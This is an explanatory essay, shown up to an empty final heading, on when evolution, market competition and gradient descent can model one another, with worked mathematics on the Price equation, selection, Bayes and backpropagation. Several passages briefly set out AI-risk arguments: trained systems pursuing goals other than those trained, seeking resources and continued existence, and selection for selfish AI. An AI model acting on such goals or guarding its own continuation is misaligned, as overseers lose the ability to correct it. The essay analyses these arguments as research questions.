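# When evolution, markets and gradient descent can and cannot stand in for one another

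## The three processes and what an analogy between them claims

Natural selection, market competition and gradient descent all improve things through many small changes, without anyone designing the result in detail. Natural selection shapes living things, markets shape prices and firms, and gradient descent, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, shapes the numbers inside an AI model. Each is an optimizer in the broad sense of a process that repeatedly changes something so that it does better on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. That measure, called the selection target, is reproductive success in biology, profit among firms, and an error score or a reward in AI training.

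People who understand one of these processes often use it to predict another. Economists have reasoned from biology to business since at least the 1950s. Writers on AI risk argue that an AI may end up caring about something other than what its training rewarded, just as most humans care little about spreading their genes as such, even though natural selection favoured humans who spread them. How far such an inference holds depends on how the processes work and on what kind of similarity the inference needs.

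### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates. In Darwin's own example, longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and leave more pups, which also have long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. Many rounds of selection on many traits can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

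Biologists keep count with fitness, the expected number of descendants or copies of a type, usually relative to the population average. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and every animal carries two copies. Write $p$ for the share of A among all copies and $q$ for the share of a. The share of A in the next generation is then

$$p' = \frac{w_{AA}\,p^2 + w_{Aa}\,pq}{w_{AA}\,p^2 + 2w_{Aa}\,pq + w_{aa}\,q^2}$$

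where each $w$ is the fitness of animals with that pair of copies. Put in fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and A goes from 50% to 56% in one generation. Starting from 90% it reaches only 92%, because little variation remains for selection to act on.

### Markets

Two different processes go by the name of "the market", and an argument by analogy has to pick one.

In price adjustment, prices move until supply meets demand. Suppose that at £10 an umbrella, shoppers want 140 a day and shops offer 100. The shops sell out and raise the price. At £12, shoppers want 120 and shops offer 120, so the price stops moving. The price has changed, but the shops and shoppers are the same ones as before.

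Market selection is the process in which successful firms or traders gain share or wealth and unsuccessful ones shrink or exit. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) illustrates it with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic shifts, although no traveller has changed course. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. When wages rise, every businessman may truthfully report that he has not adjusted his workforce, but firms that use less labour relative to capital have lower costs and survive more often. The average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, even if no firm has changed its own.

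Price adjustment looks more like gradient descent, since it repeatedly makes small changes to one list of numbers, while market selection works by survival in a varied population and so looks more like natural selection. An argument that competition will favour ruthless AI systems depends on market selection, so evidence about how well prices clear markets does not support it.

### Gradient descent

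A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

The smallest case has one parameter, $w$, and predicts $y$ as $w$ times $x$. Take one data point, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, and start at $w = 1$. The prediction is 2, and the loss, the squared error, is 16. The gradient is $2(wx - y)x = -16$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ moves up by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large language model uses the same kind of step on billions of parameters at once. Backpropagation makes this feasible by computing, in one backward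 pass, how much each parameter contributed to the error. In practice, engineers estimate the error on a sample of the data at each step, which makes the method "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD.

Language models go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network to predict each token (a word-sized piece of text) from the ones before it. The network receives hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) says the reward usually comes from either a second network trained on human preferences or a rule that checks answers against a reference. Developers commonly apply reinforcement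 learning in a later stage called post-training. In Claude Opus 5's post-training, Anthropic aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company wrote for it.

### Three meanings of "stand in for"

Someone who says that evolution can stand in for AI training may mean that the same equations govern change in both, that both favour the same kinds of trait, or that both lead to the same outcome, so that what happened to humans will happen to AI. The literature often doesn't distinguish between these claims. The claim about outcomes has the most practical interest.

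The claim about equations has solid support. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection part and a transmission part. The paper uses it to derive natural selection, Newton's method and stochastic gradient descent from one formula. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove more specifically that training a network by randomly mutating its weights, and accepting or rejecting the mutants according to their loss, is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise in the limit of small mutations.

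Neither result predicts what a given process will produce. Frank calls the shared formula "not an empirical hypothesis"; it is a way of dividing up change, and the quantities in it must come from the process being studied. In the gene example, A took over the whole population under the earlier fitness values. If the mixed animals are instead the fittest, at 1 against 0.8 for both pure types, the same formula and starting point give a different outcome. The share of A falls from 90% to 88% in one generation and keeps falling until the two versions are at half each, where they stay.

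When two systems obey equations of the same form, measurements of one can be used to predict the other, provided the inputs are known and it is clear which quantities correspond. Engineers have predicted stresses in a twisted structure this way by measuring water in a system of pipes. Nobody has a table of corresponding quantities for evolution and AI training.

The claim about traits can also be true when the claim about outcomes is false. Alchian noted that how common a behaviour becomes depends on both the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it does well once tried. A process may therefore favour a trait that never appears. Blume and Easley (2002) separate the two claims in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. They ask whether market selection favours profit-maximising firms and, if so, whether a model of firms growing and shrinking makes different predictions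 from a model that assumes maximisers from the start.

### The form of the argument

Most of the arguments at issue have this shape:

1. The source (human evolution, say) had feature F.
2. F caused outcome O.
3. The new case (AI training) has F.
4. So expect O in the new case.

Without the causal step, we could infer that any two things alike in several ways are probably alike in one more, which would permit far too many inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, and "is congruent with", among line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected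 to the inferred one, and that the new case not be known to lack any essential property or cause present in the source.

Even a good analogy may give us only a reason to investigate. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. He noted that sharp points attract electricity, asked whether they would also attract lightning, and called for an experiment to find out.

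Disputes usually concern step 3, whether F carries over. Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* that the economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian on this ground in 1952. Penrose held that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to think the two cases have enough in common. She argued that firms fail this test because people run them deliberately, to make a profit, whereas mutations have no purpose.

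In AI safety, the same dispute appears in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that human evolution is the only known example of an outer optimization process producing an inner general intelligence, and that the intelligence did not end up wanting what the process selected for. He grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but thinks the differences are irrelevant. Simplicia answers that evolution selected only for the spread of genes and gave no other guidance, whereas developers can supply as much guidance as they like, including billions of examples of the output they want. Doomimir replies that developers then train the model with reinforcement learning.

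The two agree on most of the facts but disagree about which feature of human evolution was F. If F was just search by an outer process that produced a general intelligence, AI training may well share it. If F was the thinness of the feedback, pretraining lacks it, though reinforcement learning may bring some of it back. One historical case cannot settle this, because all its features occurred together. Selective breeding offers more cases, but they point both ways. The dialogue mentions that breeders made dogs loyal, but also that when people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less.

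These comparisons also depend on first choosing what corresponds to what. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman pairs gradient descent with evolution, and human learning with in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The more common pairing matches gradient descent with learning within a lifetime, which gives the human evidence quite different implications for AI. Buckman concedes that it is awkward for Buckman's pairing that large models have more parameters than human DNA can store and start a session knowing far more than a newborn.

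### How the borrowing began

Darwin drew an analogy between animal breeding and natural selection. In a letter of 1860, he wrote that breeders' success made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and that the theory's real support was the range of facts it explained.

Economists in turn borrowed from biology. Alchian's 1950 paper matched heredity, mutation and natural selection with imitation, innovation and positive profits. Penrose replied in 1952, and in 1953 Milton Friedman used a selection argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. These arguments may have owed less to biology than they appeared to. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, reads Alchian's paper as a statistical argument in biological language, and Alchian remarked in a footnote that the likeness to statistical mechanics was no coincidence. Penrose also had a political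 worry, that talk of natural selection made the growth of big firms seem inevitable, though Levallois reports that Penrose later praised evolutionary thinking in economics. Economists were still arguing in 2007 over whether to start from biological theory or from the observed behaviour of firms.

The analogy with evolution entered AI safety in the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about evolution as an optimizer without a mind. No training process then produced anything close to a general intelligence, so the comparison was with a hypothetical process. Simplicia complains of having heard "the same analogy to an unrelated field" for fifteen years and asks for evidence about gradient descent instead. This complaint has grown stronger as researchers have gained trained models to study. The analogy is now most useful for situations nobody has observed, such as an AI far more capable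 than its developers, but it is also hardest to check in those situations.

### Four differences and five arguments

Four differences between the processes decide most of these disputes. The first is credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of a system contributed to the overall result. Backpropagation does this for each parameter, while reproduction and profit are results of a whole organism or a whole firm. Second, natural selection and market selection work on a population of variants competing side by side, while ordinary training alters a single model step by step. Third, the processes carry different things forward. An animal passes on its genes and little of what it learned, a firm's habits spread by loose imitation, and a training step keeps every parameter it does not change. Fourth, the selection targets are set in different ways. Developers write the loss or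 the reward, customers and rivals together determine profit, and nobody chose reproductive success as the target.

Five arguments by analogy depend on these differences.

- Any strong enough selection process must produce rational agents.
- Trained minds will not want what their training selected for, a conclusion that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw partly from the human case.
- AI will go through a "sharp left turn", a moment when its abilities generalise widely and suddenly while its alignment does not.
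- Agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.
- Competition among AI developers and their systems will select for selfish AI, as competition among organisms selected for selfish behaviour.

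## The mathematics the three processes share

Natural selection, a betting market and a statistician updating beliefs can all follow the same rule, which multiplies the share of each variant, bettor or hypothesis by a measure of its success. Gradient descent follows a different rule that agrees with selection only under certain assumptions, so how useful the mathematics is to an argument about AI depends on whether those assumptions hold.

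### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published the equation that bears his name in 1970. It compares two groups, usually parents and their offspring. Let parent $i$ make up a share $q_i$ of the first group and have a trait value $z_i$, such as leg length. Its offspring make up a share $q_i'$ of the second group and have an average trait value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$. Define the parent's fitness as $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, which makes average fitness equal to 1. The change in the average trait is then

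$$\Delta \bar z = \sum q_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum q_i z_i$$

$$= \left(\sum q_i w_i z_i - \sum q_i z_i\right) + \sum q_i w_i \Delta z_i$$

$$= \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much fitness and the trait rise and fall together, and E is an average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Selection is the change that comes from some parents having more offspring than others. Transmission is the change that comes from offspring differing from their own parents.

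Suppose half the wolves in a population have 80 cm legs and a fitness of 1.2, and the other half have 70 cm legs and a fitness of 0.8. The average leg length is 75 cm. If pups match their parents exactly, 60% of the next generation has long legs and the average rises to 76 cm, so the selection term is 1 cm. If every pup's legs instead end up 0.5 cm shorter than its parents', the transmission term is −0.5 cm and the average rises only to 75.5 cm.

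Price also showed that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Here fitness rises by 0.04 per centimetre and the variance is 25, so the selection term is again 1 cm. The derivation does not involve genes, so the equation applies equally to firms and their market shares.

### One calculation with three meanings

If two types of bacteria each make up half of a population and have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, the next generation is 60% the first type and 40% the second. Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. Biologists call this rule the replicator equation.

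Now suppose two bettors have £100 each. Ann puts £60 on rain and £40 on a dry day, and Bob does the reverse. They split the £200 pot in proportion to what each staked on the outcome that occurs. It rains, so Ann receives £120 and Bob £80, which is 60% and 40% of the total. Both were using the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that such bettors always redistribute wealth according to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

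Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for a forecaster who thinks two weather models equally likely to be right. One model gave rain a 60% chance and the other gave it 40%. After it rains, the forecaster multiplies each model's prior probability by its likelihood, the chance it gave to rain, and divides each product by their sum. The first model's probability becomes $0.5 \times 0.6 / (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.6$.

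| | What has shares | What multiplies each share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Types in a population | Fitness: 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Betting | Bettors' wealth | Payout per pound held: 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Bayes' rule | Probabilities of hypotheses | Likelihood over average likelihood: 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5 |

The match continues over time. All three go from 60/40 to about 69/31 after another round with the same fitnesses, or another rainy day with the same bets and forecasts.

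Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently noticed that selection matches Bayes' rule. Both treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. The reverse does not hold, because an animal's fitness may depend on which other animals are around, while a hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on how probable its rivals are. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cites a result from *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that no Bayesian update reproduces selection combined with mutation.

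Shares also don't show whether the total population is growing or shrinking. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines fitness as the likelihood times a factor that depends on the environment. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, a factor of 2 gives the fitnesses above, 1.2 and 0.8. A factor of 1.5 gives 0.9 and 0.6. Because both are below 1, both types are dying out, but their shares still move to 60/40.

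### Where gradient descent differs

Gradient descent would adjust the first bacterial type's share, $p$, in whichever direction raises average fitness. (Raising fitness and lowering a loss are the same operation with the sign reversed.) Average fitness is $1.2p + 0.8(1-p)$, which has a slope of 0.4 at every value of $p$. With a step size of 0.25, $p$ rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, as it does under selection.

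From other starting points the two disagree. Selection changes the share by

$$\Delta p = p(1-p) \times \frac{0.4}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is average fitness and $p(1-p)$ is the variance. If the first type starts at 1% of the population, selection raises it to 1.5%, while the gradient step raises it to 11%. If it starts at zero, selection does nothing, and the gradient step still raises it to 10%.

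Selection cannot favour a type until mutation or migration introduces it, because an absent type has no offspring. Gradient descent can move to a setting that no existing network has, as it did when the parameter in the earlier one-parameter network went from 1 to 1.8. However, it follows the slope at its current position, which gives no information about a better setting on the far side of a worse region.

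This difference affects what we can infer from the absence of a trait in evolution. The trait may have brought no advantage, or no ancestor may have had even a rudimentary version for selection to act on. The second explanation applies less well to gradient descent, which can build toward a feature from any point where the gradient leads to it.

### Frank's law, term by term

Frank's formula puts this difference into one of its terms:

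$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of numbers, either the average traits of a population or the parameters of a model.

The force, $\mathbf{f}$, is the slope of performance with respect to each number on the list. For wolves, it might be the extra fitness from each added centimetre of leg length. For a neural network, it is the gradient of the loss with the sign reversed.

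The metric, $\mathbf{M}$, is a table of numbers that rescales the force and can redirect it. In natural selection, $\mathbf{M}$ contains the variance of each trait and the covariances between traits, which measure how they vary together. Suppose that leg length in the wolves has a variance of 25 and a covariance of 10 with ear length. Each extra centimetre of leg raises fitness by 0.04, while ear length has no effect on fitness. Selection then lengthens the legs by $0.04 \times 25 = 1$ cm and, because of the covariance, the ears by $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$ cm. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every parameter and no links between them, so a parameter with zero slope stays where it is. Newton's method, an older optimization technique, divides the force by the curvature of the performance surface, so it takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly.

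A population's variation determines its $\mathbf{M}$. Strong selection uses up that variation, which slows further change in the same direction until mutation replenishes it. Engineers, by contrast, choose $\mathbf{M}$ themselves. For example, CMA-ES is an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm that perturbs parameters at random, scores the variants and moves toward the better ones. It is designed to keep enough variation to continue improving.

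The bias, $\mathbf{b}$, covers systematic changes that the current slope does not cause. Frank derives it from Price's transmission term, so it includes the half-centimetre drop in height between the parents and their grown pups. In AI training, bias can come from a rule that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, or from momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps.

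The noise, $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, averages to zero. In SGD it comes from sampling the data. In a population it corresponds to genetic drift, which is chance in who survives and breeds.

Frank starts from populations and reaches single models by taking a limit. As the variants get closer to their average, the slope of fitness across the population becomes the ordinary gradient at that average. The population then has no spread to determine $\mathbf{M}$, so it has to come from something else, such as a step size the engineer picks.

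### When selection follows the gradient

Frank's law writes selection and gradient descent in the same form. Several proofs show the stronger result that a particular kind of selection takes gradient steps on average.

The simplest case is a parent with one numerical gene. In each generation the gene mutates by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and the mutant competes against an unmutated copy. If the score rises by 2 per unit of the gene, the mutant is better or worse by 0.2. Suppose the better mutant wins 60% of the time and the worse one wins 40%. The average uphill move is then $\tfrac12(0.6 \times 0.1) - \tfrac12(0.4 \times 0.1) = 0.01$. If the slope doubles and the odds become 70% and 30%, the average move doubles to 0.02. The lineage therefore climbs in proportion to the slope on average, with random variation in each step. The same reasoning applies with many genes, because the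 parts of the mutations perpendicular to the slope cancel out on average.

The argument needs five assumptions:

- The score depends only on the genome, and the scoring rule never changes.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length. DNA is a string of discrete letters.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction. If some directions are likelier, the average step leans toward them.
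- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population has only one or two members, and they do not exchange genes.

The last assumption can be relaxed. A larger population behaves the same way if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. Many mutations can also circulate at once, provided that genes mix through the entire population, so that each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effects. In this second case, the population cannot split into separate species.

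The assumption of a fixed score is much harder to do without. Suppose that peaceful hens lay $20 - 12p$ eggs a month each and bullies lay $24 - 12p$, where $p$ is the share of bullies in the coop. A bully always lays four more eggs than a peaceful hen, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers will end up with only bullies. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, average output falls from 20 eggs to 12. Gradient ascent on average output would instead reduce the share of bullies.

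The mutation procedure that Whitelam and colleagues matched to gradient descent randomly changes every parameter of a single network at once, with changes of typical size $\sigma$. It always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises the loss by $\Delta U$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where $\beta$ controls how strict the test is. For small $\sigma$, the equivalent step size is $\beta\sigma^2/2$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is 0.00005, a thousandth of the step size in the earlier one-parameter example, so random mutation would need roughly a thousand trials to make the progress of one gradient step. The proof holds for any network design, but it doesn't extend to schemes in which several networks exchange parameters or mutations alter the wiring.

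*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts instead from a model in population genetics. The model assumes one copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations so rare that each has time to spread before the next arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes, scores each separately and keeps the best. As the number of tries goes to infinity, the best change converges on the SGD step if the loss surface is smooth, the slope is not zero and the steps are small. This happens because, among all tiny steps of a given length, the one along the gradient improves the score most, and enough random tries will come arbitrarily close to it.

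"Enough" can be a very large number. With three parameters, one random direction in four lies within 60 degrees of the gradient. With a hundred parameters, the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use gives about one in 20 million, and language models have billions of parameters. Their class of algorithms also excludes any method that combines the results of several trials, including the classic genetic algorithm, which imitates sexual reproduction.

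Conversely, Grimmer (2026) asks in *Direct From Darwin* which training algorithms count as faithful simulations of evolution. In the model, the population reproduces asexually and mutates blindly, and no individual's fitness depends on the others. If the variants form a narrow bell curve, their average moves uphill in log fitness by the slope times the variance, so the variance is the learning rate. A population descended from one individual begins with no variance, so its average does not move at first. If mutation adds a variance of $\mu^2$ in each generation, the average moves by $\mu^2$, $2\mu^2$ and $3\mu^2$ times the slope in the next three generations.

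To keep the variance at a chosen level, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen sub-group of the descendants. The random choice shifts the average, which is genetic drift. The variance of this drift must equal $\mu^2$ minus the change in the group's variance. If $\mu^2$ is 0.01, holding the learning rate steady requires noise with a variance of 0.01, and cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.03 requires noise with a variance of 0.03. SGD with exactly this noise validly simulates one lineage in an asexual population. Ordinary training does not add noise by this formula, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

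Adam, which Grimmer calls arguably the most widely used optimizer in deep learning, needs further changes. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move in their direction even where the current slope is zero. A population cannot do that, because without differences in fitness it moves only by drift. Grimmer replaces this momentum with extra variance along the direction of past progress, which amplifies selection but has no effect without it. Adam also sets its step size partly from the slope it has just measured. A population's variance cannot depend on a slope it has not yet experienced, so the altered version uses earlier slopes. Both the original and the altered Adam solve a standard test problem, a narrow curving ridge, that plain noisy gradient steps fail to solve. Even so, an equivalence between evolution and SGD does not automatically cover a network trained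 with Adam.

### Objections to the word "equivalent"

The proofs establish a closer match in the average direction of movement than in anything else. Step size, for example, matches only under some conditions. In ordinary gradient descent, a slope twice as steep produces a step twice as long. Whitelam and colleagues recover this behaviour only when their procedure sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If it rejects every such change, the average step has length $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ however steep the slope. Both versions select the better variants, but they correspond to different training algorithms.

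The noise also differs. In SGD it comes from the data, so it is correlated across parameters. A batch that happens to contain a lot of French moves all the parameters involved in French together, even if their gradients cancel out over the full dataset. Mutations that are equally likely in every direction move those parameters independently of one another.

Even the match in direction is weak evidence that the processes are alike. If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to lie along it. Almost any procedure that tries small random changes and is more likely to keep the better ones would show the same match, including procedures that differ greatly in speed and in the solutions they reach.

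Grimmer criticizes Frank's law on different grounds, calling it "taxonomic rather than generative". The law can be used to sort an algorithm's parts into force, metric, bias and noise, but not to identify what fitness landscape or manner of reproduction would produce that algorithm in nature, or whether any could. Adam, for example, fits the law easily, although no population could behave as Adam does. Grimmer also objects that Frank adds the noise term to complete the formula, without deriving it from genetic drift.

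A similar dispute surrounds the Price equation. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team", and replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. On this view, the equation defines selection, and predictions have to come from more specific models.

The Price equation is true by definition, but it can still help settle arguments. Biologists disagreed for decades over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives or because it helps groups. Gardner credits the equation with largely resolving this dispute by showing that the two accounts divide the same covariance in different ways.

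### What a shared update rule permits

A result that follows from the shared rule alone carries over wherever the rule's assumptions hold, but other results carry over only as hypotheses. For example, biologists have found that populations with high mutation rates evolve genomes that tolerate mutation, even when fitter but more fragile genomes exist. Machine-learning researchers have a similar idea, that SGD tends to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and that these solutions work better on new data. Kucharavy and colleagues used their equivalence to apply a result from genetics to this idea. The result suggested that flatness has more to do with a network recognising features in several redundant ways than with how well it performs on new data. They then tested this hypothesis on networks that read handwritten digits.

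The shared mathematics gives much less support to the argument that trained minds will not want what their training selected for. That argument concerns systems that score equally well in training but pursue different things elsewhere. If a difference in goals has no effect on the score, the force does not favour either goal. The outcome then depends on the starting point, the noise, the bias and the metric, which are the parts that evolution and AI training do not share. Goals could still change as the wolves' ears did, by being tied to something that does affect the score. Those ties run through genes and development in animals, but through parameters that serve several behaviours in networks, so even a perfect match between the two forces would not settle which goals change this way.

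The argument that competition will select for selfish AI depends on systems affecting one another's success, as the hens do. Every equivalence proof above assumes there are no such effects, but the replicator equation allows them. The mathematics of selection can therefore apply directly to this argument, with AI systems or the firms that build them as the competing types, even if gradient descent is not a form of evolution.

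## How each process works out what caused success

A gradient step and a long run of random mutations can move a network in the same average direction, but the mutations need far more trials. This is because gradient descent assigns credit to each parameter, while natural selection assigns it only to the whole animal. Markets do some of each, since every good has its own price but profit and bankruptcy apply to a whole firm.

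### Prices as derivatives

Suppose a steel mill turns $x$ units of ore into $2\sqrt{x}$ units of steel, so that each extra unit of ore yields less steel than the last. A carmaker gets 3 cars from each unit of steel, and a car sells for 10. Four units of ore make 4 units of steel and 12 cars, which sell for 120. To find what a little more ore would be worth, backpropagation starts at the end of the chain and works back:

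1. One more car adds 10.
2. One more unit of steel makes 3 cars, so it adds $3 \times 10 = 30$.
3. More ore adds steel at a rate of $1/\sqrt{x}$, which is 0.5 at $x = 4$, so it adds $0.5 \times 30 = 15$ per unit.

The same pass also gives the derivatives for the firms' own settings. The mill's output is $A\sqrt{x}$, where $A$ is its efficiency, currently 2. Raising $A$ adds steel at a rate of $\sqrt{x} = 2$, and steel is worth 30 (from step 2), so the derivative for $A$ is 60. Because values like the 30 are reused, a network with a billion parameters needs one backward pass instead of a billion separate experiments.

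A competitive market produces the same numbers. Carmakers will pay up to 30 for a unit of steel, and competition among them keeps the price from settling lower. A mill that sells steel at 30 and uses $x$ units of ore buys ore until the last unit costs as much as the revenue it adds, $30/\sqrt{x}$. If the mill uses 4 units, the price of ore must be 15.

John Wentworth argues in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* that the match between market prices and backpropagation is general. His example is a chain of companies that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into polyethylene, and polyethylene into Tupperware. Each company maximises its own profit, and the resulting price formulas are the same as those of backpropagation. The price of each intermediate good, measured in Tupperware, is the derivative of final output with respect to that good. Nobody needs to understand the whole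 chain. In the same way, a steel mill manager considering a better furnace needs to know the price of steel but doesn't need to know anything about cars.

The argument requires a market at equilibrium and firms too small to move prices. Away from equilibrium, Wentworth says only that the market behaves like "an unusual variant of gradient descent". Large firms are a more serious problem for the argument. *Learning in Markets* (2021) proves that when firms with market power each follow the gradient of their own profit, the result can be chaos, even with two firms and one good. Each firm's gradient is correct as long as the other firms don't change what they do, but they all change at once, and prices can swing unpredictably.

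Small firms that take prices as given can do better with a rule called proportional response. A baker who earned 60% of last round's revenue from bread and 40% from cakes divides the next round's investment in the same proportions. *Learning in Markets* proves that this rule leads to equilibrium if every firm starts with some money in every good.

### Causes that nobody pays for

Now suppose each unit of ore causes pollution that costs the neighbours 8, and nobody charges for it. Another unit of ore is then worth $15 - 8 = 7$ to society, but its price stays at 15 because neither the mill nor the carmaker bears the cost of the pollution. Economists call such a cost an externality.

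If ore costs 15 per unit to mine, the mills will keep using 4 units. The cars bring in 120, mining costs 60 and the pollution costs 32, which leaves a net benefit of 28. A charge of 8 per unit would raise the mills' cost to 23 per unit, so they would cut back to about 1.7 units, and the net benefit would rise to about 39.

Backpropagation would also give 15 if engineers left the pollution out of the loss, since it computes the derivative of whatever formula they supply. Backpropagation and prices give different answers when the harm falls on someone inside the chain. Suppose the fumes don't bother any neighbours but spoil the paint at the car plants, which costs carmakers 8 per unit of ore. Backpropagation gives 7, because it follows every route from the ore to the chain's total profit, including the fumes. The price of ore is still 15, because prices assign credit only along routes where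 somebody pays. Mills don't pay for the spoiled paint, and no single carmaker can clear the air by buying less steel.

Departments within a firm usually don't charge each other for their work. Managers set targets that only roughly track what each department adds to profit. Market selection is coarser still, because firms grow or fail on their total profit. A supermarket with excellent buyers and a useless training course may beat its rivals, and the course then survives too.

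### One score per organism

Natural selection has the same difficulty in every generation. A gazelle with thousands of genes might leave three surviving young, a number that depends on all those genes together and on luck. The effect of one gene shows up only in averages across many gazelles that differ in other respects. If gazelles with a certain variant leave more surviving young on average, the variant spreads.

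The averages are misleading when two variants keep occurring together. Suppose a bacterium has a mutation that lowers its fitness by 1%, and one of its descendants acquires another that raises fitness by 5%. Bacteria reproduce by copying their whole genome, so later descendants have both mutations and a net advantage of about 4%. They take over the population, and the harmful mutation goes from rare to universal. Biologists call this hitchhiking. *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974) showed that when a favourable gene spreads, it also reduces neutral variation (differences that don't affect fitness) in the stretch of chromosome around it. The paper estimated that in populations of a million or more, this effect matters more than the spread of neutral variants by chance.

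Recombination, the shuffling of parental DNA in sexual reproduction, breaks up these accidental pairs. Some offspring inherit the useful mutation without the harmful one, so they have the full 5% advantage and outbreed the rest. Recombination also brings together useful mutations that arose in different ancestors. Without it, two lineages that each have a useful mutation can only compete until one dies out, along with its mutation.

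Experiments with yeast show both benefits of sexual reproduction. Biologists kept yeast for about 1,000 generations and made some populations reproduce sexually every 90 generations. The sexual populations adapted faster. In the asexual ones, once a mutation was common enough to detect, it was about equally likely to take over whether or not it altered a protein, and some clearly harmful mutations took over too. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations took over, nearly all of those altered a protein, and the biologists found no harmful ones among them.

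It is less clear how often hitchhikers are harmful. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses another set of asexual yeast, in which only about 3% of the hitchhiking mutations did significant harm and about 80% appeared neutral. The paper suggests that most mutations do a little harm, but too little for the usual growth tests to detect individually. It estimates that 88% of mutations slow growth by less than 1% each, and that many of them together have a considerable effect.

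Useful variants can also fail to spread. *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* concludes that hitchhiking may substantially slow the build-up of weakly favoured adaptations. Without recombination, a slightly useful gene may have roughly the same chance of taking over as a useless one if other favourable genes sweep through the population often enough.

Even a gene that increases copying errors can spread by hitchhiking, because it tends to be inherited with the useful mutations it causes. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* (Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski, 2011) tested such a gene. It became more common in every asexual population of yeast with two sets of chromosomes and less common in every matching sexual population. But it also declined in asexual yeast with one set of chromosomes, and it directly reduced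 the yeast's fitness by enough to explain a decline by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that recombination caused the decline in the sexual populations by separating the gene from useful mutations.

### Information gained per generation

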